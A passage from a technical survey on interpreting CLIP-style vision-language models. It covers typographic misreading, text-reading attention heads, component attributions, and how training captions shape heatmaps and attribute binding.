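Cao and colleagues at Apple tested the opposite approach on a larger scale. About 40% of their 1.1 billion training images contained text. They trained one model on the full set and another on the 0.7 billion images without text, using the same number of training steps. Removing the images with text raised accuracy on ImageNet from 68.66% to 70.77%. They then added the name of an easily confused category to every test image. On these images, accuracy was 35.73% with the full set and 68.78% with the filtered one. Blurring the text instead of discarding the images protected the model much less against the added names and didn't improve its accuracy on normal photographs.

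These results raise the serious possibility that when a map highlights lettering, the model is matching the caption by reading the text. They also show that this reading depends on the training data, so a map from one CLIP model is weak evidence about another.

### Logos and annotations in image-to-image scores

In *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (Nature Machine Intelligence, 2025), Kauffmann and colleagues explained the similarity between pairs of images and found several cases of this kind. For example, PubMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP, rated chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients as similar because of text-like annotations on both images.

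The researchers trained a simple classifier on PubMedCLIP's image vectors to detect COVID-19. Its overall accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%, but among images from one of the two sources, it classified 40% of the patients without the disease as having it. They also trained a classifier on CLIP's vectors to distinguish eight kinds of truck. Its accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5% when they added a logo to every image, because the logo no longer helped to identify garbage trucks.

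This evidence shows that CLIP's image vector contains information about logos and annotations, but not that this information affects the score with a particular caption. Two images of garbage trucks with the same logo have vectors that share a logo component, which raises their dot product. A caption's vector may have almost no component in that direction. In the notation of integrated Jacobians, the logo's patch vector φ can have a large product with the logo's patch vector in another image and a product close to zero with the token vector ψ of "truck". The product with the caption may also be large if the caption includes the company's name or the model associates the logo with garbage trucks, so the user has to test the caption in question.

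### How often misleading text changes the answer

Text that contradicts the picture measures reading more directly. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,162 photographs of everyday objects, each beside a sticky note with a handwritten word for something unrelated, such as "taxi" next to a clock. It also includes two edited copies of each photograph, one with the writing covered in the note's own colour and one with the writing replaced by typed letters.

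They tested 99 dual encoders by comparing each picture with two texts, the object's name and the word on the note. With the writing covered, most models nearly always chose the object. Handwritten words lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points, and typed words by 36. The table gives the accuracy of four models.

| Model | Training data | Writing covered | Handwritten | Typed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
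| CLIP, large, 14-pixel patches | OpenAI's | 99.1% | 40.1% | 26.6% |
| CLIP, base, 32-pixel patches | LAION-2B | 98.5% | 74.7% | 56.2% |
| CLIP, base, 16-pixel patches | LAION-2B | 98.7% | 69.2% | 52.3% |
| SigLIP, base, 16-pixel patches | WebLI | 99.2% | 81.4% | 75.5% |

OpenAI's models did worse than the others at every size, even though Lin and colleagues found that the LAION-trained model responds more strongly to words on a blank background. The results can differ because the blank images contain no object, while SCAM measures the balance between an object and a word. A model can respond strongly to lettering and still choose the object if it responds to the object even more strongly.

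The SCAM results support the suspicion about filtering with CLIP scores. A base-size model trained on an unfiltered web collection chose the object in 88.7% of the photographs with handwriting. The same kind of model did so in 71.2% when its training pairs had been selected by OpenAI CLIP score. Smaller patches also seem to make models more vulnerable, judging by the two LAION-trained models in the table. This is a drawback for anyone who wants detailed heatmaps, since models with smaller patches may also be better at reading text in the image.

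The 26-point drop comes from a test with only two possible answers, the wrong one being written in the image, so it doesn't measure how often CLIP misreads ordinary pictures. In a normal search, few of the competing captions match a word in the picture so exactly. Errors can still have serious consequences when CLIP identifies objects for another system. In Iranmanesh and Liu (2026), *Not What You Asked For*, stickers misled a simulated household robot in 67.8% of 59 trials, and the robot sometimes picked up and delivered the wrong object.

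### A test that separates reading from seeing

In SCAM, the text and the object support different answers. In the doll example they support the same one, so a correct answer doesn't reveal which of them the model used. Four versions of the picture can separate their effects. One version contains both the doll and the lettering, two contain only one of them, and the last contains neither. The caption stays the same. With invented numbers, the scores might be:

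| | Lettering present | Lettering removed |
|---|---|---|
| **Doll present** | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| **Doll removed** | 0.29 | 0.20 |

Starting from a picture with neither, the doll adds 0.07 and the lettering adds 0.09. Their interaction, calculated as in the first section, is

$$0.32 - 0.27 - 0.29 + 0.20 = -0.04$$

The negative value means that the doll and the lettering are partly redundant, because they provide some of the same evidence.

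A map that highlights the lettering would be faithful here, because removing the lettering from the full picture lowers the score by 0.05, while removing the doll lowers it by only 0.03. Yet the doll alone is nearly enough, bringing the score to 0.27. If the best competing picture scores 0.25, a search for this caption would return the right picture even with the lettering painted over. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from the map, though it is accurate, that the search succeeded only because the model read the label.

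These four scores are for the whole caption. To find out how much they depend on the word "doll", a user can mask that word and recompute them, which takes only one more run of the text encoder.

| Visible in the picture | Full caption | "doll" masked |
|---|---|---|
| Doll and lettering | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Doll only | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Lettering only | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Neither | 0.20 | 0.19 |

With the doll in the picture, the lettering adds 0.05 to the score of the full caption and 0.01 to the score of the caption without the word "doll", so the interaction between the lettering and the word is 0.04. With the doll removed, this interaction is 0.08. The interaction between the doll and the word is 0.01 when the lettering is present and 0.05 when it is not.

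FIxLIP averages over such cases. If each region counts as one player and everything else stays visible, the link to "doll" at *p* = 0.5 is 0.06 for the lettering and 0.03 for the doll. At *p* = 0.7, the values are 0.052 and 0.022. The lettering looks at least twice as important as the doll, although it adds only slightly more when each appears alone. As with the two dog patches, only the full FIxLIP model would show the redundancy, as a negative value between the two image regions.

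Suppose instead that the scores for the full caption were 0.32 with both the doll and the lettering, 0.21 with only the doll, 0.31 with only the lettering and 0.20 with neither. The doll would add just 0.01, and the model would depend almost entirely on the lettering. Because the heatmap is rescaled to its own maximum, it could still look much like the one in the first example.

Making the pictures is the difficult part. Covering a note with its own colour, as Westerhoff and colleagues did, changes very little else. Removing a large object leaves a hole that an editing program has to fill, and the repair may affect the score. Painting over other areas of the same size, as Lin and colleagues did, helps estimate that effect. Another option is to swap objects and labels instead of removing them. Photographing a doll and a toy car, each once with the label "doll" and once with the label "car",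 gives the same two-by-two design, and all four pictures look normal. The differences in score then measure the effect of a matching object or label compared with a mismatched one.

### When text is legitimate evidence

Some captions describe text in the image. In "a sign that says dollar", the last word refers to the lettering, so a link between the two is grounding in the strict sense. The same is true of a brand name and its logo, or a book's title and its cover. Lin and colleagues point out that slogans and logos are a normal part of what web images convey, and they don't recommend treating all text as noise.

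A label on a bottle is a less clear case. A label that reads "milk" is good evidence that the bottle contains milk, and a person would use it too, especially if the bottle is opaque. Matching the word to the label is still not grounding, because the label doesn't show the milk. Whether this matters depends on the purpose. Reading labels is useful when someone searches for a product by name, but it is a problem when a medical model is supposed to find signs of disease and instead reads annotations that a hospital added after the diagnosis.

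Training only on images without text can also make a model worse at matching captions that depend on text. Lin and colleagues trained BLIP, a related model that can also write captions, on different selections of LAION and tested how often its first choice of picture for a caption was correct. On pictures where the caption depends on text, it was correct in 70.1% of cases after training on images with text and 31.8% after training on images without it. On ordinary photographs from COCO, training on images without text gave the better result, 50.0% compared with 42.9%.

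A model that relies on written text can fail when the text doesn't match the object. For example, a model that identifies milk by the label on the bottle will fail if someone refills the bottle with paint. That risk is acceptable for some uses. A map can show users that the model depends on the label, but not whether the label is reliable.

### Switching off the heads that carry text

Editing the image tests whether the lettering matters. Researchers can also leave the image unchanged and block the route by which text reaches the image vector. This tests whether the model is recognising the word, because a label could also affect the score through its colour or shape.

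In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) first looked for the layers in which information about written words appears. They added the name of a wrong category to each picture, then trained simple classifiers on the class token's vector after every layer, some to identify the object and others to identify the written word. Information about the object built up gradually. Information about the word was weak in the early layers and rose sharply in the second half of the network, until the classifier identified the word more than 99% of the time. The attention operations added information about the word, while the feed-forward networks tended to reduce it.

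They then searched for the attention heads responsible. On 10,000 photographs with text added at the bottom, they measured how much of the class token's attention to patches went to patches with text. If *T(x)* is the set of text patches in image *x*, a head's score is

$$T_h = \sum_x \frac{\sum_{i\in T(x)} A^h_{0i}(x)}{\sum_i A^h_{0i}(x)}$$

Here *A₀ᵢ* is again the class token's attention weight on patch *i*, and the sum in the denominator includes every patch. Hufe and colleagues went through the heads from the highest score to the lowest and switched off each one if doing so improved accuracy on pictures with misleading words. They stopped before accuracy on normal pictures fell by a full percentage point. In the base-size model they switched off 8 of 144 heads.

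On pictures with misleading words in them, drawn from 100 ImageNet categories, accuracy rose by up to 22.06 points. On the normal pictures, it fell by less than one point. The drop was slightly larger on some other datasets, such as 1.74 points on aircraft types for one model. The models also became much worse at reading. Their accuracy at matching a picture of a word to the right entry in a list fell by 8.6 to 30.5 points.

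Hufe and colleagues also varied the attention in these heads rather than only switching them off. The less the class token attended to the patches, the less the written word influenced the answer. For a picture of a firearm with the word "banana", the probability of "firearm" rose from 3.2% in the original model to 75.4% after they reduced this attention. The pixels were the same in both cases, so this is causal evidence that the heads transmit information about the written word.

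Hufe and colleagues found that using a text-recognition program to find and blur the words was a better defence than switching off the text heads, with accuracy on the misleading pictures 1.7 to 10.8 points higher across all five models. But blurring can't show how the model uses the text, so for a single map the two approaches work best together. If blurring "dollar" and switching off the text heads lower the score by similar amounts, the lettering probably matters because the model processes it as text. If only blurring lowers it, the patch may matter for another reason, or the model may process the text outside those heads.

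The text may well still affect the model by other routes. The intervention changes only what the selected heads add to the class token, so the patch vectors keep their information about the text, and a later head could pass it on. Systems that use the patch vectors directly also remain vulnerable, as Hufe and colleagues acknowledge. SigLIP 2 has no class token, so the method would need a different design for that model.

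### Finding the heads without labels

Hufe and colleagues needed labelled images to decide which heads to switch off. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) identify the heads from unlabelled images. They train a small network that breaks down each head's output into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. For every feature, they collect the images that activate it most. These images look alike if the feature responds to an object, such as a Siamese cat, but may have only similar words in common if it responds to lettering.

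To measure this, Liu and colleagues calculate the average cosine similarity between the CLIP vectors of the images, which they call the Clarity Score. They then select heads whose features have an unusually low average score for their layer. This measure is in some tension with the work of Kauffmann and colleagues, since CLIP can rate two images as similar because they share text. That would raise the score of some text features and make them harder to detect. A second measure uses images with text added in known places to calculate how much the text patches promote each feature. In the late layers, heads with a low Clarity Score tend to have a high value on this second measure, which gives the method independent support.

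Liu and colleagues make the class token attend only to itself, instead of to the patches, in the selected heads. The table shows average accuracy across five CLIP models on normal pictures and on three sets of photographs with misleading words.

| | Normal pictures | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% |
| Dyslexify | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% |
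| Clarity Score | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% |
| Text attribution | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% |
| Clarity Score, adaptive | 81.4% | 67.7% | 76.8% | 68.4% |

The largest gain for a single model was 46.9 points. Average losses on normal pictures were between 0.4 and 1.0 points for the two basic versions, but the largest model lost 2.9 points in one case.

The adaptive version reduces this cost by suppressing a head only when its output is unusually large. For head *h* and image *x*, let *φₕ(x)* be the length of the vector that the head adds to the class token. Liu and colleagues measure its mean *μₕ* and standard deviation *σₕ* on images without text, and suppress the head if

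$$\frac{\varphi_h(x)-\mu_h}{\sigma_h} > \theta$$

In the largest model, this reduced the loss from 2.9 to 0.4 points. The threshold *θ* was chosen by testing it on pictures with misleading words, so this step requires labels. The same quantity could also help interpret a heatmap. If the map highlights a patch with lettering but none of the text heads has an unusually large output, reading is a less likely explanation for the highlight.

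Neither group computed interaction maps before and after its intervention, though this would be a natural next experiment. If turning off the text heads removed the link between "doll" and the "dollar" patch but kept the link to the doll, that would support both the map and the interpretation. An unchanged map would be harder to explain. With integrated Jacobians, the same heads would have to be off at every step along the path from the reference input, and turning off heads before the layer of attribution would change the vectors that the method starts from.

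Kauffmann and colleagues intervene much earlier, removing the feature maps in one of CLIP's first layers that respond most strongly to text. They aim to correct the image vector once for every classifier built on it. A layer this early probably does not yet recognise whole words, so this approach may also remove information about edges and shapes that objects share with letters. Switching off late heads is a more specific test of whether the model recognises written words.

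### Dividing the score among internal components

A third approach divides the score among components of the image vector instead of regions of the picture. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the class token's final vector as a sum of components from a large dictionary. Their dictionary has 30,000 entries, of which 64 are active for any image. Each entry has a fixed direction, and its activation *aⱼ* measures how strongly it is present. They estimate its contribution to the score *s* as

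$$R_j = a_j\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial a_j}$$

This approximates how much the score drops when the component is set to zero. In deletion tests on the large CLIP model, deleting components in the order of this ranking lowered the score faster than following a simpler method that only compares each component's direction with the caption.

The difference between the two methods matters for rendered text. Leaving out a normalisation step and the autoencoder's error, let the image vector be *x* = Σ*aⱼvⱼ* and let the caption vector *t* have length one. The contribution is then

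$$R_j = \frac{a_j}{\lVert x\rVert}\left(v_j\cdot t - s\,\frac{v_j\cdot x}{\lVert x\rVert}\right)$$

The first term in the brackets is the match between the component and the caption. The second appears because CLIP scales the image vector to length one, so any component that makes the vector longer reduces the weight of the others. A component for the name on a bag may therefore lower the score even if it has no connection with the caption.

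Suppose an object component has an activation of 1 and a dot product of 0.3 with the caption. A text component at right angles to it has an activation of 0.5 and a dot product of 0. The image vector has a length of 1.118, and the score is 0.3 / 1.118 = 0.268. Without the text component the score would be 0.3, so the true contribution of the text is −0.032. The formula gives −0.054, which has the right sign but overstates the effect because the formula uses the slope at the current activation to estimate a large change. Setting the text component to zero and recomputing the score avoids this error.

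Dreyer and colleagues used these contributions to search for mistakes. For each ImageNet category, they recorded how much each component usually contributes to the score of a correct image. They then looked for images from other categories that scored high because one component contributed far more than usual, and inspected them by hand. They found over 220 cases of four kinds: ambiguous words such as "crane", compound nouns such as "Egyptian cat", text in the image, and misleading visual associations. Unlike the four-picture test, this search can find reliance on text without anyone suspecting it first.

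The components have no position in the picture, so they can't replace a map. Another CLIP-type model names each component by choosing the label that best fits the images that activate it. If those images contain the same word, the naming model may also respond to the written word and label a text component as an object, so the method includes looking at the images.

Dreyer and colleagues also found that putting a phrase such as "an image of" before the category name in the caption made the models less likely to confuse an object with its written name, although this helped less with ambiguous words. A quick check for the doll example could therefore be to compare the map for "doll" with the map for the same word in a longer caption. Rewording reduces the problem but does not remove it, since accuracy fell by 26 points in Westerhoff and colleagues' tests even though they used OpenAI's standard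 phrases.

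## How training captions shape the maps

A map can mislead even when the picture contains no writing. Caption writers tend to name certain objects together, mention the main object first and leave out most details. A model trained on such captions can learn to link a word to a region that doesn't show what the word names.

### Objects that usually appear together

In the tennis example from the first section, a model could lower the loss as much by relying on the court as by relying on the racket. The loss differs between these strategies only when a batch contains one object without the other. If the batch includes an empty court, a model that matches "racket" to the court may score that picture as highly as the correct one. The correct picture's probability then falls to 1/2, which adds log 2, or 0.69, to that caption's term in the loss. If such pictures are rare, training seldom corrects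 the mistake. An interaction map of this model would faithfully show positive values between "racket" and the court.

Moeller and colleagues looked for such cases among the failures of their own maps. They selected COCO objects whose boxes contained less than 20% of the positive values for their names, about 200 image-caption pairs for each of three models. They sorted the pairs by hand into five categories:

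- scenes whose objects usually appear together, such as bathrooms, offices and baseball fields
- maps that extend slightly beyond the box
- objects that are covered or only partly visible
- objects that the model confused with something else
- unusual or difficult scenes

The first category made up about half of the failures in all three models. This fits the racket explanation, but Moeller and colleagues don't say how common these scenes are among the successes. If half of all test pictures showed kitchens, streets and sports grounds, half of the failures would too, even if the type of scene made no difference. Many objects in these scenes are also small, and a small box can easily contain less than 20% of the values.

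Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, measured the effect of co-occurrence more directly. For pairs of words in the captions of LAION-400M, a web collection, they calculated the pointwise mutual information:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(c_1,c_2)=\log\frac{p(c_1,c_2)}{p(c_1)\,p(c_2)}$$

The pointwise mutual information (PMI) of two words is zero if they occur together as often as chance predicts. If each word appears in 1% of captions and both appear in 0.5%, they occur together 50 times as often as chance predicts, and the PMI is ln 50, or about 3.9. Dividing the joint frequency by the words' separate frequencies keeps rare words from distorting the comparison.

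Qu and Xie then generated 200,000 pictures, each combining an ImageNet category with another object, and tested how accurately a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M classified them by that category. Accuracy rose with PMI (correlation 0.97) and was 14 percentage points higher for the 5% of pairs with the highest PMI than for the 5% with the lowest. The gap was only slightly smaller for a much larger model. When they pasted small pictures of other objects into real photographs, the gap was 10 points.

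The pasting experiment shows that a companion object affects the score for the main one. In an interaction map, a frequent companion might have a positive value with the main object's name, while a rare one might have a value near or below zero. But Qu and Xie measured classification, not interaction maps. They also used caption words as a stand-in for the objects in the pictures, so their results can't show whether the effect comes from how people write captions or from which objects appear together.

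They tried to fix this by fine-tuning on photographs with pasted objects. This cut the gap from 10 points to 1 on new photographs of the same kind, but barely changed the link between PMI and accuracy on the generated pictures.

### Differences between training sets

Moeller and colleagues compared six models with nearly the same architecture, using the same method and boxes. They also fine-tuned each model on the training set of COCO or Flickr30k and tested it on other images from the same dataset. The table gives the median pointing-game energy, which is the share of a word's positive values that falls inside the object's box.

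| Original training data | COCO | COCO, fine-tuned | Flickr30k | Flickr30k, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's | 72.3% | 78.0% | 64.4% | 73.4% |
| LAION | 49.4% | 71.1% | 38.2% | 54.6% |
| DFN | 46.5% | 71.4% | 35.4% | 53.1% |
| MetaCLIP | 44.2% | 57.5% | 37.0% | 49.2% |
| CommonPool | 43.0% | 57.7% | 36.7% | 44.6% |
| DataComp | 38.5% | 72.4% | 32.8% | 50.7% |

Before fine-tuning, the OpenAI model's energy on COCO was almost twice that of the DataComp model. The reason is hard to identify because OpenAI hasn't released its training data, and the other training sets differ in their images as well as their captions. A model that does well on this test can still make other errors. For example, OpenAI's models were the most easily misled by written words in the sticky-note tests.

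Some of the difference may come from the method, since integrated Jacobians also did much worse than other methods on SigLIP 2 in the collage test. Running FIxLIP on the same six models would show whether the ranking holds. Even with integrated Jacobians, the ranking depends on the measure. The DFN model has more energy inside the COCO boxes than the CommonPool model, but its strongest patch falls inside the box less often (54.3% vs. 58.8% of cases).

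### Why sheep do better than snowboards

Energy also varies greatly between kinds of object. In the LAION model, the average was 0.92 for sheep and 0.07 for snowboards. Bears and elephants also had high averages, while cell phones and baseball bats had low ones.

One explanation is that the model links "snowboard" to the whole scene. *What Vision-Language Models 'See' when they See Scenes* (2021) describes a photograph with snowboarders in the background. CLIP gave the word "resort" a probability of 99% and "snowboard" 1%. CLIP gave the higher probability to the word for the scene in 63% of such comparisons. *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026) found that CLIP's heatmap for "boat" included the boat's surroundings and its heatmap for "motorcycle" included the rider.

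But sheep have a typical setting too. *Improving CLIP Training with Language Rewrites* (2023) gives five captions for one picture of sheep, and all five mention grass or a hill. If appearing together were enough to make the model confuse sheep with grass, the map for "sheep" should spread over the grass.

Captions may also name some objects less reliably than others. Four of the five sheep captions use the word "sheep", but only two of the five captions for a surfing picture mention the board. The others say that someone is surfing or riding a wave, which makes the board obvious. Researchers use the term "reporting bias" for this tendency to leave out obvious details. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) identifies this bias as a key reason models trained on captions struggle with some kinds of reasoning, and presents evidence that more data and larger models don't solve the problem.

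Box size is a simpler explanation for part of the difference. A larger box would contain more of the energy even if the map were random, so the 0.07 for snowboards could be close to chance, and part of the 0.92 for sheep could come from larger boxes. Dividing each energy by the box's share of the image would make the classes easier to compare.

### What fine-tuning on COCO changes

Fine-tuning raised the LAION model's energy by 21.7 points on COCO and 16.4 on Flickr30k, and moved the DataComp model from last to second on COCO. Box size can't explain these gains, because the boxes stayed the same. The LAION model improved most on horses, benches, giraffes, airplanes and clocks. In one picture, its value for the surfboard was negative before fine-tuning, but afterwards the board stood out clearly in the map.

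Moeller and colleagues trained the models with the ordinary contrastive loss for five epochs (passes through the data), without showing them any bounding boxes. They conclude that the models "seem to require explicit exposure to some object classes" before they can link the word to the object.

That is possible, but fine-tuning changed several things at once. COCO's captions are short descriptions written by people, while much web text was never meant to describe a picture. COCO's images show everyday scenes, and its captions repeat the names of common objects. The batches were also much smaller, with 64 pairs. Any of these changes could have improved the maps. Fine-tuning may also have changed the scores of the reference inputs, which would affect the maps even if the model still used the objects in the same way.

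Testing the COCO-tuned models on Flickr30k and the Flickr30k-tuned models on COCO would show whether the gains carry over to another dataset, but not whether the captions or the images caused them.

### Changing the captions but not the images

Researchers could separate the effects of images and captions by fine-tuning four copies of the same model. Two would train on COCO images, one with the original captions and one with captions rewritten in the style of web text. The other two would train on web images, one with web-style captions and one with COCO-style captions. Researchers would then test all four on the same pointing game. If the web images with COCO-style captions produced most of the gain, the captions would be the main cause. To test vocabulary separately, researchers could keep the same object names in the rewritten captions and change only the rest of each sentence.

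No published study appears to have done this and measured the maps, but several have done part of it:

- *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* (2022) trained CLIP models on web images with captions written by another model, and tested how well the results transferred to image classification.
- *Improving CLIP Training with Language Rewrites* kept the images and had a language model reword the captions. It also tested classification.
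- *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025) fine-tuned CLIP on LAION images with new captions, some of which contained errors, and tested how well it matched images with detailed captions.

*Flow-CLIP* (2026), which tries to improve the matching of image regions to caption words, compares training on COCO with training on a web collection. The two setups differ in images, captions and number of epochs.

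*CLIP Is Shortsighted* (Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence about captions alone. Long captions usually open with a sentence that summarises the picture. An earlier method, Long-CLIP, trains on both the full caption and the summary sentence alone. Lavoie and colleagues replaced the summary sentence with the rest of the caption, keeping the images and the number of epochs the same. The share of captions for which the model ranked the right picture first rose from 82.7% to 92.6% on one test set and from 75.2% to 80.9% on another.

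They then made two more changes to the training captions, selecting sentences at random and placing padding in front of them. Swapping a caption's first and fourth sentences lowered accuracy by 9.7 points with Long-CLIP, but the same swap lowered it by only 3.5 points with all three changes. The arrangement of training captions therefore affects which words the text encoder uses. We don't know whether it also affects which regions those words are linked to, but running the pointing game on both models would test this directly.

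### The first-mentioned object and the largest one

A similar preference for what comes first appears with short captions. *CLIP Under the Microscope* (Abbasi, Nazari and colleagues, 2025) compared the vectors of captions such as "pizza and apple and desk" with those of single object names. The table shows how often each object in a four-object caption was the closest match. SBERT and SimCSE are text encoders trained without images.

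| | First object | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 56.3% | 22.7% | 13.2% | 7.5% |
| SBERT | 29.0% | 19.8% | 17.5% | 33.6% |
| SimCSE | 27.6% | 19.1% | 17.8% | 34.8% |

CLIP's text encoder strongly favours the first object, while the other two slightly favour the last. The preference for the first object also appears in a CLIP model whose tokens can attend to later ones, so the one-way attention in most CLIP text encoders isn't the main cause.

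Abbasi and colleagues tested CLIP's image encoder on rendered scenes with one large object and three small ones. The single-object picture with the embedding closest to the scene's showed the large object in 65.2% of cases for OpenAI's model and 85.5% for a LAION model. In COCO photographs, the figures were 43.0% and 39.4%. Captions are probably not the main cause of this bias toward large objects, since other vision transformers have it too. A larger object covers more patches and receives more of the class token's attention.

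Abbasi and colleagues think training passes the image encoder's preference on to the text encoder. In a sample of 200,000 LAION pairs, the largest object usually came early in the caption. A model that represents mainly the large object in the picture and the first object in the caption will therefore often match the two correctly. The text encoder's preference also grew as a LAION model's training went from 2 billion to 10 billion examples. This evidence fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because they didn't train a model on captions with the order changed.

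They also give a mathematical reason why a model can neglect part of a caption. Suppose a caption's content consists of *d* independent features. When *d* is large, the vectors of two unrelated captions are almost at right angles, so their cosine is near 0, while a correct pair has a cosine of 1. If both encoders dropped the same few features, these cosines, and therefore the loss, would barely change. Real features are not independent, but the argument shows that a low loss doesn't require a complete representation.

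Word order can also affect which caption the model chooses. Abbasi and colleagues compared correct captions with captions that named an absent object. On rendered scenes, OpenAI's model chose correctly 99.6% of the time when the correct caption began with the largest object and the wrong one began with the absent object. When these objects were moved to the end of their captions, it chose correctly 52.2% of the time. The same change lowered accuracy on COCO from 63.5% to 26.4%. Some of the COCO drop may come from awkward wording, since moving the main object to the end produced captions such as "Looking out the side of a car door window is an adorable dog".

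In an interaction map, a preference for early words would give larger values to the first object's name. The pointing game can't detect this, because doubling every value for "dog" changes neither the strongest patch nor the share of values inside the box. A better test compares the maps for "a dog and a ball" and "a ball and a dog". If the total for each word changes with its position, part of that total comes from word order. With integrated Jacobians, the map for "ball" may also include some of the dog in "a dog and a ball", where "dog" comes earlier.

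A large object would have a high total because its value is summed over many patches. Comparing the average value per patch would show whether the model also gives more weight to each part of it. Position may matter too. In an example from *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026), "dog" dropped out of the main concepts in CLIP's image vector when the dog moved from the centre of the picture to the edge. Low values for a small object near the edge may therefore mean the image vector contains little information about it, even if the model can recognise the same object elsewhere.

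### Matching colours to objects

CLIP often confuses "a yellow submarine and a blue bus" with "a blue submarine and a yellow bus". Distinguishing them requires attribute binding, which means connecting each property to the right object. A model that only detects whether yellow, blue, a submarine and a bus are present can find the right caption in nearly every training batch, because a batch rarely contains a second caption with the same words and the colours swapped.

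Gurung, Hoffmann and Brox (2025), in *Common Data Properties Limit Object-Attribute Binding in CLIP*, tested how training data affect binding by training small CLIP models on pictures of one or two handwritten digits with six properties, such as colour, size and rotation. To make one version of the data realistic, they examined 100 image-caption pairs from the web collection Conceptual 12M. About 95% of the images showed several objects, but the captions named only about 60% of the objects and described few of their properties. About 90% of the images had an object that stood out.

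The table shows how often the models preferred the correct caption to one with a property swapped between the digits. Guessing would give 50%.

| Training data | Colour | Size | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 50.5% | 54.5% | 50.9% |
| Ideal | 94.7% | 91.3% | 92.4% |
| Ideal, but with few properties in the captions | 51.4% | 60.3% | 53.7% |
| Ideal, but usually with one digit in the centre and named first | 55.7% | 57.5% | 61.9% |
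| Ideal, but with one digit often missing from the caption | 95.9% | 94.6% | 93.8% |

The ideal captions named both digits and described an average of 3.5 properties for each. Reducing that average to a realistic 0.57 brought binding accuracy close to chance, although the images stayed the same. Raising it above 3.5 also lowered accuracy, probably because a long list of words identifies a picture even if the model ignores which word belongs to which digit. Leaving out one digit in 40% of captions did not reduce accuracy.

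This is strong evidence that captions can prevent binding, at least in a simple setting. The row with a central digit is harder to interpret because both the images and the captions differ. Gurung and colleagues expect the same relationships in real data, but digits on a black background leave out much of what a web-trained model has to learn.

An interaction map may not reveal poor binding. For the caption "a yellow submarine and a blue bus", a model without binding can still link "yellow" to the yellow patches and "submarine" to the submarine's patches, so both maps would highlight the right object. Swapping the colours in the caption reveals the problem. If the model binds colours to objects, the swap should lower the value between the submarine's patches and either "submarine" or "yellow". If the maps and the score barely change, the model is matching the words separately.

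### Attempts to repair binding

A common fix, used by NegCLIP, is to train on captions with swapped words. On the realistic digit data, NegCLIP raised colour accuracy from 50.5% to 77.1%, still well below the 94.7% that ordinary CLIP training reached with ideal data. Using a larger model and larger batches on the realistic data raised colour accuracy only to 54.7%.

*ABE-CLIP* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) changes the score instead of retraining the model. It first moves the vector of each object's name towards the property the caption gives that object and away from the properties of the other objects. It then compares each caption token's final vector with every patch's final vector, averages the five highest cosines, and combines the result with the ordinary CLIP score. The table shows how often each model scored the correct caption above one with swapped properties on three test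 sets.

| | ARO-A | SugarCrepe | ABC-6K |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.9% | 64.9% | 63.2% |
| CLIP with ABE-CLIP | 67.1% | 64.9% | 66.3% |
| FG-CLIP | 64.7% | 71.0% | 72.3% |
| FG-CLIP with ABE-CLIP | 84.5% | 82.0% | 85.5% |

The gains are small for ordinary CLIP and large for FG-CLIP, a model whose training also matched image regions with phrases. Zhang and colleagues suggest that ordinary CLIP lacks good links between single words and patches, which is plausible because its training never uses the final patch vectors. The results may be slightly optimistic, because Zhang and colleagues tuned the balance between the two scores on the test sets.

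Because ABE-CLIP chooses captions with a different score, an interaction map of the original CLIP score no longer explains its choice. Part of the new score comes directly from cosine similarities between words and image patches, so a user can see which five patches counted for each word. However, the vectors for those patches may include content from elsewhere in the picture.
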